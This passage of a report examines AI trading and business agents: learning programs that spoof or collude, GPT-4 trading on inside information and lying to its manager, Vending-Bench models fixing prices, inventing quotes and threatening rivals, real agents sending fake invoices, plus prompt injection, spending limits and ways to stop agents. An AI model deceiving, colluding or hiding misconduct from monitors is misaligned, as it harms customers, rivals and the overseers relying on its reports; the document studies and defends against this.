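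The model's reasoning may fill part of the gap. If the model writes, just before placing a large sell order, that it will cancel the order once its small purchase has gone through, it records its plan at the moment that matters under the US ban. But a user who never read the program's plan may not have shared it. Investigators would also need to know what the app showed the user and when. If it showed that the agent had cancelled all of its 400 large orders, and the user then told it to carry on, the log would be evidence that the user knew about the cancellations.

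Written reasoning is not a reliable account of why a model acted. In the trading experiments by Barton and colleagues, some agents calculated how close they were to a forced sale but took positions of the same size. A model could describe a series of false orders as "offering to trade on both sides", so its explanation has to be checked against what the orders did.

The slow pace of LLM agents does not rule out spoofing. An agent that decides every four minutes cannot react within milliseconds, but Sarao left his March 2014 orders in the order book for nearly an hour and a half. An agent that can write code could also write a separate program to place and cancel orders quickly. That program's cancellation rules would be as readable as Coscia's if somebody had kept the code.

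The broker and the company that runs the agent should keep these records instead of the user, since a guilty user could delete them. The broker can store each order and cancellation with the identity of the program that sent it. The company can store the prompt, the model version, the reasoning and any code the agent wrote. Shared order numbers would let investigators match the two sets of records.

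## Experiments in which profit-seeking programs learned misconduct

Coscia and Sarao asked for software that would mislead other traders, but in a series of experiments, researchers asked programs only to make money. Some still learned to keep prices high, spoof or lie to suppliers. The older experiments used programs that started with no information about markets and learned by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have run similar tests with LLMs, whose training data already includes descriptions of price-fixing and insider trading.

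### Learning from profit alone

Many of the older programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much money each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, the program updates one estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the profit that followed and *s*′ is the new situation. The "max" term is the estimate for the best action available in *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how far one result shifts the old estimate, and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later profit count for less.

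Suppose the program estimates that an action is worth $100. It takes the action, earns $60 and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of $50. If *γ* is 0.9, the first action now looks worth $60 + $45 = $105. If *α* is 0.1, its estimate rises to $100.50. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Because *r* is its only measure of how well it did, the program learns to repeat an illegal action if that action raises *r*.

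In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to charge more than competition would allow. When one cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them again.

Retaliation keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. One undercuts the other and earns $15 that day, but the rival's response reduces the first shop's profit to $6 for each of the next three days. The first shop has gained $5 and lost $12. If a program goes through this often enough, its estimate of the profit from undercutting falls and it stops doing it.

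*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that economists doubted such programs would collude in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

### Collusion among simulated traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the question in financial markets. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value, and each maximised its own trading profit. A trader that buys heavily on such information pushes up the price, which reduces the profit available to others with the same information. They all earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each could then increase its own profit by trading a little more than the rest.

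The programs earned more than they would have by competing, without communicating. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, which resembles the punishment among Calvano's pricing programs, each program trades cautiously until the price moves so far that a rival has probably traded heavily, then trades heavily itself for a while. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs cannot distinguish a rival's order from noise. It also requires enough investors who trade without reacting to information.

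The other way requires no punishment and comes from a flaw in how the programs learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Suppose heavy trading earns $12 on average but with large swings, while cautious trading earns a steady $10. After a run of poor results, a program's estimate for heavy trading can fall below $10. The program then stops trading heavily, so it never collects the results that would correct the estimate. If a run of good results makes the estimate too high, the program keeps trading heavily, and later results bring the estimate back to $12. The lasting errors therefore all favour caution. Programs that learn by the same rule share this bias, and an investigator who looks for punishment of rivals will find none.

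In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent. This matters legally because US competition law mainly prohibits agreements. Programs that independently keep prices high may therefore break no rule, even though other investors lose money with or without an agreement. Similarly, a program that spoofs without anyone's intent may fall outside the spoofing ban.

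Yang (2025) noted in slides discussing the paper that the results describe programs whose learning has stabilised. This is a practical limitation because real markets may change before that happens.

### A penalty for spoofing

Learning programs can also discover manipulation that is plainly illegal when a person does it on purpose. In a 2020 simulation, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable strategies and recombines them. The algorithm arrived at market manipulation as the best strategy, although he had not designed it to do so.

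*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a Q-learning trader would learn to spoof, and also tested a remedy. The simulated stock market had 1,010 other traders, including ten fast programs that predicted price moves from the order book. The Q-learning trader's reward was its profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It could buy, sell, place buy orders just below the market price and cancel them.

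Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector that scored sequences of 20 order messages from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). When he let the Q-learning trader pursue profit without restrictions, its average score was 0.755, not far below the 0.842 of another spoofing program with fixed rules.

One remedy put a penalty in the reward. If a trade made a profit of *r* and the detector's score was *Θ*, the program received only

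*r*′ = *r*(1 − *Θ*).

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 therefore counted as $100. The alternative did not change the reward but made the program less likely to choose any action that would make its recent orders look like spoofing.

| Trading program | Average spoofing score | Average daily profit | Average daily loss of the fast order-book traders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Could not cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
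| Profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Penalty in the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Detector adjusted the choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The penalty reduced profit by about two-thirds and the spoofing score by about 90 percent. It also removed the profit-only program's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thought came from decoy orders that traded by accident.

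It is less certain whether the penalty stopped manipulation. With the penalty in place, the order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to the program as they did to the one that could not cancel orders. Some of that difference may come from legitimate use of waiting orders, and some from manipulation the detector had not learned to recognise. Byrd acknowledged that his method can only discourage what the detector recognises, and he had trained the detector on spoofers he wrote himself.

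Another weakness of the formula is that it shrinks the profit from spoofing but never turns it into a loss. A spoofed trade that earns $1,000 and scores 0.6 still brings a $400 reward, more than an honest trade that earns $300. The formula therefore rewards the program for finding profitable orders that look only moderately suspicious. Subtracting a fixed fine could remove that incentive, but false alarms would then punish honest trades too.

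### How wording changed an LLM's prices

LLMs need no training in a particular market, which removes one of the doubts about Calvano's programs. Fish and colleagues gave LLMs a similar pricing task. Two firms sold similar products that cost $1 each to make, and a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. It could not contact its rival, and nobody told it that the rival was a program. Its top priority was to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run".

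The firms would charge about $1.47 if they competed for each round's profit, while a monopoly that owned both would charge $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they reminded the model not to take "actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales.

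With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was $1.69, about 15 percent above the competitive level. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Lack of knowledge does not explain the difference, because with each prompt the model answered yes all 20 times when asked whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more. But the prompts differed in several phrases, so the experiment cannot show which phrase mattered most.

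GPT-4 wrote plans for itself after each round, which sometimes included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these plans affected its decisions, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced the plans with such a warning. In 3,024 trials, the warning raised the next price by about four cents on average. Advice to undercut lowered the price by about the same amount.

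GPT-4 punished its rival only weakly. When the rival's price was ten cents lower in one round, GPT-4's price in the next was only about one cent lower with the profitability prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the undercutting prompt. GPT-4 seems to have avoided price cuts partly because it expected a harsher response than it would have received.

When the two firms used different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting prompt earned more. A business seeking the highest profit therefore has some reason to choose that prompt if its rival doesn't.

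The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 in 21 runs, and the average price was $1.79. Prompt wording also affected results in auctions, where a buyer gains by paying less. GPT-4 bidders made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 percent when it stressed that higher bids win more often.

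### Insider trading under pressure

Keeping prices high without an agreement may be legal, but insider trading is not. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio. It received messages saying that the company was struggling and needed better results. A simulated colleague then gave it inside information about a merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading.

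GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those, it gave its manager a false reason for the trade. Instructions against illegal trading made this less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had arranged the pressure, the tip and the lack of good alternatives, so the result shows what the model could do in such a situation, not how often one would arise.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure and fraud with newer models. The researchers gave agents simulated businesses to run and told them to make money, but many of the businesses went bankrupt. Some of the tools available to the agents were illegal, and across 58 runs, the researchers found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. They repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 even newer models.

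*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in test scenarios. These cases show that newer models can still act illegally, but not how often they do so compared with GPT-4.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The company Andon Labs has run the longest series of tests. In its original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), LLM agents ran a simulated vending machine, and their performance often deteriorated over time. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It has to set prices, order stock and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The prompt tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its year-end bank balance.

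In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and the Claude models that followed it also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

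Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found less price-fixing than before and none of the other deception. In one case, the model accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened a competitor with a price war for charging less than the agreed price. GPT-4 had only expressed concern about price wars in its notes, whereas Opus 4.8 could threaten one by e-mail.

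Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs traced to ordinary mistakes rather than to honesty. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, overpaid honest suppliers and often left its machine mostly empty.

The next release partly reversed the improvement. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The samples are small, and a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

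Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke them. It broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, or about $1.42 per simulated year. That figure alone doesn't prove it broke its promises, because it doesn't show how much it owed them.

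In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models, each in six solo runs and four Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion, but all three models deceived suppliers.

| Model | Average solo balance | Price-fixing with rivals | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Yes, less than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
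| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Started every cartel in five Arena runs | Lied about a cheaper offer |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined agreements | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Hid duplicate shipments |

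Four games are too few to conclude that these models don't collude. A model that colluded in a quarter of its games would have a 32 percent chance of not colluding in any of four.

Agents could succeed without fixing prices. GPT-5.5 refused every proposal to fix prices and finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September without colluding, and only GPT-6 Astra, which averaged $15,515, has a higher solo score. But GPT-6 Sol also kept goods without paying, so its result doesn't show that a fully honest agent would do as well. To measure how much the deception earned, researchers would have to run the same model with and without it, as Byrd did with spoofing.

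### Would the models do this outside a test?

The simulated markets are simple. Prices stayed above the competitive level even when Fish and colleagues made demand vary at random and gave one firm a better product, but these markets had only two sellers, whose costs never changed. Agreements are usually harder to sustain among many sellers, and a newcomer could undercut them all. Fish and colleagues cite research that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is consistent with the experiments, but successful firms may be more likely to buy such software.

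A prompt can also invite misconduct. An agent told to "do whatever it takes" could reasonably conclude that its owner doesn't mind lying, which is a serious objection to treating Vending-Bench scores as a measure of how models behave under ordinary business instructions. The scores are still relevant, because a customer who wants to get rich could easily give a trading agent a similar instruction. The objection applies less to Fish and colleagues' experiments, in which the prompts asked only for long-run profit.

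The models may also have treated the tests as games, much as an otherwise honest person might lie in the board game Diplomacy, where lying is part of play. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down one agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain. Misconduct could therefore rise or fall if the models were unaware that they were being tested.

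Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents, each running on a different model, had $300 in real money, a computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". They could contact real people. After e-mail providers blocked its messages, the agent using Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Another, using Grok 4.5, collected the e-mail addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam.

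None of the seven agents earned any revenue, and most spent the majority of their time asleep. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the fake invoices immediately. With only one trial per model, the experiment can't show how common fake invoices would be, and the prompt also invited the agents to put money first. But the fake invoices went to real people, so deception is not confined to simulated customers.

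### What the remedies achieved

Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by changing the instructions. A firm that cares less about the future should fear a price war less, so they told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In 12 runs, the average price was again $1.69. The model's plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The instruction did not mention collusion, so the result is weak evidence of how well a direct ban would work.

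Fable 5's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that a written ban on price-fixing is enough. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A rule in the prompt may be stronger than one the model produces itself, but its effect still depends on what the model classifies as price-fixing.

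Asking a model about its intentions is even less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. Several honest sellers could each receive that assurance and still end up charging too much. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who warned companies in May 2026 that "the model did it" is not compliance.

Training can reduce misconduct, as it did with Opus 4.8, but the improvement may not last beyond one version. Andon Labs published its results for Fable 5 only 12 days after those for Opus 4.8. A business that had tested the older model and then upgraded would have been relying on an outdated test.

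The threat of being caught had some effect. The Arena lets agents report one another for unfair behaviour, and Opus 4.8 considered whether its agreement was "something I'd get reported for", decided that the rules did not forbid it, and went ahead. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is most harmful. If so, monitoring would deter only misconduct that the model expects to be detected.

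Reading a model's notes can help detect misconduct, but a simple keyword search would miss most of it. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans mentioned a price war, although prices were high throughout the experiment. Fable 5 was easier to catch because it sometimes called a proposal "technically collusion", but a search for "collusion" would still have missed the phrase "market stabilization".

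Software could check some promises without interpreting the model's words, for example by matching every refund an agent promises with a payment and alerting the owner when one is missing. High prices are harder to judge. Fish and colleagues could calculate the competitive price because they had chosen the formula for demand, but a regulator would have to estimate that price from sales in a market where sellers may already be charging too much.

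## LLM agents with real money: a shop, a crypto wallet and brokerage accounts

In early 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs had an LLM agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money by agreeing to almost anything its customers asked for. In Andon Labs' simulations, by contrast, some models cheated their suppliers and customers.

### Project Vend: how the shop lost money

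The experiment, called Project Vend, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the nickname Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and e-mail suppliers. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler.

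Anthropic traced the steepest loss to metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

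Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25 percent off to Anthropic staff, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. At that discount, a drink that costs the shop $3 must be listed at $4 just to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, that training influenced the model much more than the instruction to make a profit. A checkout that blocked any price below cost would have prevented the worst sales, whatever the model had agreed to on Slack.

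### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed several things at once:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times; among the most effective changes |
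| The inventory always showed what each item had cost | Meant to prevent sales at a loss; no separate result |
| Claudius could send payment links and collect money before ordering | Meant to reduce the risk of customers not paying; no separate result |
| A second agent, "Seymour Cash", supervised Claudius | About 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
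| A third agent handled custom clothing and gifts | Many of its products made a decent profit |

The supervisor's results were worse than they look, because a refund costs the shop more than a discount. Suppose the shop gives 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $4 in a week, for a total of $140. If discounts then fall by 80 percent and refunds triple, it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which also cost $140.

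Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor had not helped much and might have done harm, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. If an agent accepts 20 percent of bad deals, a supervisor that also misses 20 percent cuts that to 4 percent when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, but makes no difference when it misses the same deals.

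It is hard to say how much the new procedures helped, because the models improved at the same time and employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. But the procedures had a clear advantage over the supervisor, because they made Claudius look up a fact before it answered and did not rely on another model's judgment.

Claudius could still agree to things it should not have. One engineer asked to fix the price of onions for January, and Seymour Cash drew up a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose to $0.80, the shop would pay the customer $60. A 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law. A list of permitted transactions would have blocked the deal, because a snack shop has no reason to sell futures, but a spending cap would not have caught such a small contract.

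Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay suppliers, so the agent always had to ask a person before buying. Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency, directly controlled its money.

### Lobstar Wilde: a tip of 52 million tokens

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an agent a crypto wallet. The agent's goal was to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. A stranger on X then asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $310 in cryptocurrency) to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent instead sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, its entire holding and about 5 percent of the total supply.

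Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the transfer at $250,000, and SolanaFloor puts it at about $441,000. Both figures are paper values. The token had so few buyers that the recipient got only about $40,000 for the transferred amount.

Pash blamed a session reset, according to DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. A crash erased the agent's record of what was in its wallet. When it rebuilt that record, it treated the whole holding as tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

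BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) gives another explanation, a decimal error in which the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation fits the facts better, because an agent that mistook its holding for a new purchase would naturally send all of it, whereas a slip of three decimal places would have matched the entire holding only by coincidence.

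A hard limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked the payment under either explanation, even if the software had valued the tokens at only $40,000. A balance check would not have stopped it, because the agent did own the tokens. A limit that applied only to SOL would also have failed, much as the price caps at Knight and UBS did not cover the runaway orders.

The limit also has to survive a crash. If the agent had kept a $500 rule in its own notes, the fault that erased its record of the wallet might have erased the rule too. The wallet's software should store the limit and a running daily total, so that an agent that loses its record of sending a tip cannot keep resending it past the limit.

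### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Even the intended tip was a payment to a stranger with an unverified story. The stranger asked openly, but someone can also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a web page, an e-mail or a product description that an agent will read while doing something else. An LLM receives both its owner's instructions and the outside material as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey.

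Project Vend's customers could mislead Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, without hiding anything. During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the shop's new chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

Better training can make a model harder to deceive, but a wallet's owner also needs protection when deception works. A spending limit enforced outside the model provides this because it restricts payments even if the model has been deceived. With a cap of $100 a day, an attacker who deceives the model can take at most $100 a day. A list of approved recipients protects even better against theft, though it makes the agent less useful for shopping at new stores.

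Trading agents are exposed in a different way, because a false story can make money for its author even if the agent never pays the author. Robinhood plans to offer its customers' agents a paid tool that tracks which stocks people are discussing on social media. Anyone who wants to push up a small company's share price could then write posts for agents to pick up. A list of approved recipients would not help, since the agent would place ordinary orders with its own broker. Limits on position size and on trading in small stocks would reduce the harm.

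### Limits on what an agent can pay

Robinhood's card for agents has its own number, so an agent using it cannot see the customer's main card. Only the customer can change the agent card's spending limit. Payment companies can also issue a card that stops working after one purchase.

A signed mandate is more specific. The customer uses a cryptographic key to sign a statement of what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. The payment system then refuses any purchase that doesn't match. The signature shows that nobody, including the agent, has altered the terms since the customer approved them.

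Suppose a customer wants a pair of headphones for no more than $50. The controls would stop different mistakes:

| Control | One $5,000 purchase | The same $50 purchase made 20 times | The wrong item for $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $50 per payment | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Cap of $200 per month | Stops it | Stops it after four | Does not stop it |
| One-use card with a $50 limit | Stops it | Stops it after one | Does not stop it |
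| Signed mandate for one pair of headphones, up to $50 | Stops it | Stops it after one | Stops it only if the system checks the item |

The last column is the hardest to fix. A payment system receives the amount and the shop's name, but often not a list of the items. Even when it receives a description, a dishonest seller can call a box of cables "headphones", and the customer then has to rely on a refund or a dispute. More convenient mandates are also weaker. "Refill my fridge for up to $150 a week" can cover hundreds of purchases that the customer never considered individually.

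### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood opened its trading platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened one by 29 September, which is about half a percent of its customers.

Agents were then using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, calls these transactions, but using a tool can mean looking up a price. That is about 200 uses a day for each account, which is much more plausible for lookups than for trades.

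In September Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app, for customers who don't want to connect one themselves. Its controls now differ by product:

| | Customer's own trading agent | Agent in Robinhood's app | Credit card for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | Deposit in the agent account | Deposit in the agent account | Up to the customer's spending limit |
| Approval | Agent previews orders "when appropriate" | Required for each trade unless the customer turns it off | Only if the customer turns it on |
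| Way to stop it | Disconnect the agent | Turn approval back on or switch off a repeating task | Delete the virtual card |

Requiring approval by default is an improvement, because many customers never change a default. But Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a task around the clock and can look for trades overnight. Customers can't approve trades while they sleep, so those who want overnight trades have a strong reason to turn approval off. These customers would need hard limits most, and Roberts says they will be able to limit how much the agent trades at a time.

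The separate account protects a customer's money better than their data. According to The Information, an agent can analyse holdings across all of a customer's Robinhood accounts. Once an outside AI company receives that data, its terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

Roberts names eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase as firms that offer similar connections, and Finder adds the broker Webull. These connections use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets an agent find and use a company's tools. The protocol carries the agent's request to the broker but doesn't limit the size of the trade, so protection can differ greatly between brokers that use it.

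Some firms give the agent less freedom. Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Kraken, another crypto exchange, keeps a person involved in decisions, while SoFi's Composer follows rules the customer sets beforehand. Fixed rules are easier to test than an LLM's decisions, though a bad rule will still lose money. Where brokers let customers restrict which securities an agent may trade, Miczulski advises doing so. This can keep the agent out of thinly traded stocks.

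### Why a capped account does not cap the effect on the market

A separate deposit limits how much one customer's agent can lose on shares bought without borrowing, but it doesn't limit how far many agents together can move a price. If 5,000 agents each hold $3,000 of shares in the same small company and all decide to sell, they will put $15 million of shares up for sale.

The fall in price also affects people who have no agent, and shares that the customers hold in other accounts. If the price fell 10 percent, someone with $3,000 of the stock in an agent account and $50,000 of it in a retirement account would lose $300 on the first and $5,000 on the second.

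Two features of Robinhood's plans could make agents more likely to act together. Customers can choose among models, but many will probably pick OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna because it is free until the end of 2026. Robinhood's example of a Loop also checks the market every morning. If thousands of agents run the same model on the same data at the same time, they lose the protection that scattered timing gave in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

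Approvals would spread the orders out, since customers answer their phones at different times, and some customers would refuse to sell. Robinhood could also spread out automatic trades by starting each Loop at a random minute within the hour. It could also monitor how much of one stock all agents combined are trying to sell, and slow them down when that amount is large compared with normal trading.

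### How to stop an LLM agent

Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap, but that is only the first step in stopping it. The company's disclosures warn that AI strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Typing "stop" into the chat is the least reliable way to stop an agent, because the model may read the message late or misread it. The broker should instead revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it place orders, and only then cancel its waiting orders. Otherwise, the agent can replace each cancelled order with a new one.

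Revoking an agent's credentials leaves its open orders in the market. Suppose an agent has placed ten limit orders to buy $500 of shares each, and the customer disconnects it because prices are falling. If nobody cancels the orders, the fall can fill all ten, leaving the customer with another $5,000 of shares. The disconnected agent can no longer cancel them, so the broker's software has to do it automatically. Some orders may still fill before the cancellation arrives, so the customer then needs an accurate list of the account's holdings.

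The agent may also have started other agents or scheduled tasks. If these have their own credentials, they keep running after the main agent stops. A broker can prevent this by tying every credential to one permission from the customer, so that withdrawing that permission stops them all. The broker cannot stop a sub-agent that uses an account at another company. The customer has to know that this sub-agent exists and disconnect it separately.

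It is harder to cut an agent off from a crypto wallet, because anyone with a copy of an ordinary wallet's private key can spend from it and no company can cancel the key. The owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the agent spends it. A safer design keeps the money in a contract on the blockchain that gives the agent limited powers, which the owner can revoke.

Somebody then has to decide what to do about open positions. Shares bought without borrowing can usually wait. Options expire, and the holder of a futures position may have to add money every day the price moves against it. Both need a plan before the agent starts. For a shopping agent, the equivalent is a hotel booking with a free-cancellation deadline, since deleting the card doesn't cancel the booking.

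Restarting an agent is also risky, as Lobstar Wilde's session reset showed. The software should give the agent a fresh list of holdings and orders from the broker instead of letting it resume from its own notes. A person should also check that list before the agent can trade again.

### What authorities said in 2026

The Bank of England has paid the most attention to AI agents trading in the same direction. In April, a committee of the UK Parliament published a letter in which Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was testing whether herding among AI agents could deepen a sell-off.

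In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulations to find out which design choices make agents herd. Breeden also suggested exploring safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

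Stopping only the agents would be less disruptive than halting everyone, and a similar freeze worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation. But exchanges would need to know which orders come from agents. Brokers could label orders from agent accounts, though this would miss agents that customers run through ordinary accounts. The freeze would also stop any agents that were about to buy.

Breeden noted that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Ordinary Robinhood customers are therefore already giving agents more freedom than many professionals do. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. On payments, she said it was unsettled how customers authorise a series of transactions and who is liable for a wrong one.

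In the United States, FINRA has mostly offered brokers points to consider. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. In January, Ruppert's post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which created no new requirements, listed agents that execute trades among six types that brokers were beginning to explore.

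This advice suits agents that a broker runs itself, but it fits less well when customers bring their own, because an AI company that FINRA does not regulate may hold the model's prompts and reasoning. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these third-party agents.

On 23 June seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about that gap (Foster, Sherman and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, and whether it has studied herding and prompt injection. They also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

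The members asked for answers by 31 July. Two weeks after that deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply.

The market access rule already answers part of the letter, but its limits are meant to protect the broker and the market, so an order that would empty a customer's account can easily pass them. The letter also asks whether a broker's other duties to a customer change when the customer uses a third-party agent. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like acting on a friend's.

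## Who pays for a program's mistaken trades

When a program makes a mistaken trade, the money it loses usually goes to whoever took the other side. The law can let that party keep it, undo the trade, or make someone else cover the loss, such as the exchange or the company that built the program. US exchanges' power to cancel erroneous trades saved Goldman most of its possible loss but did little for Knight.

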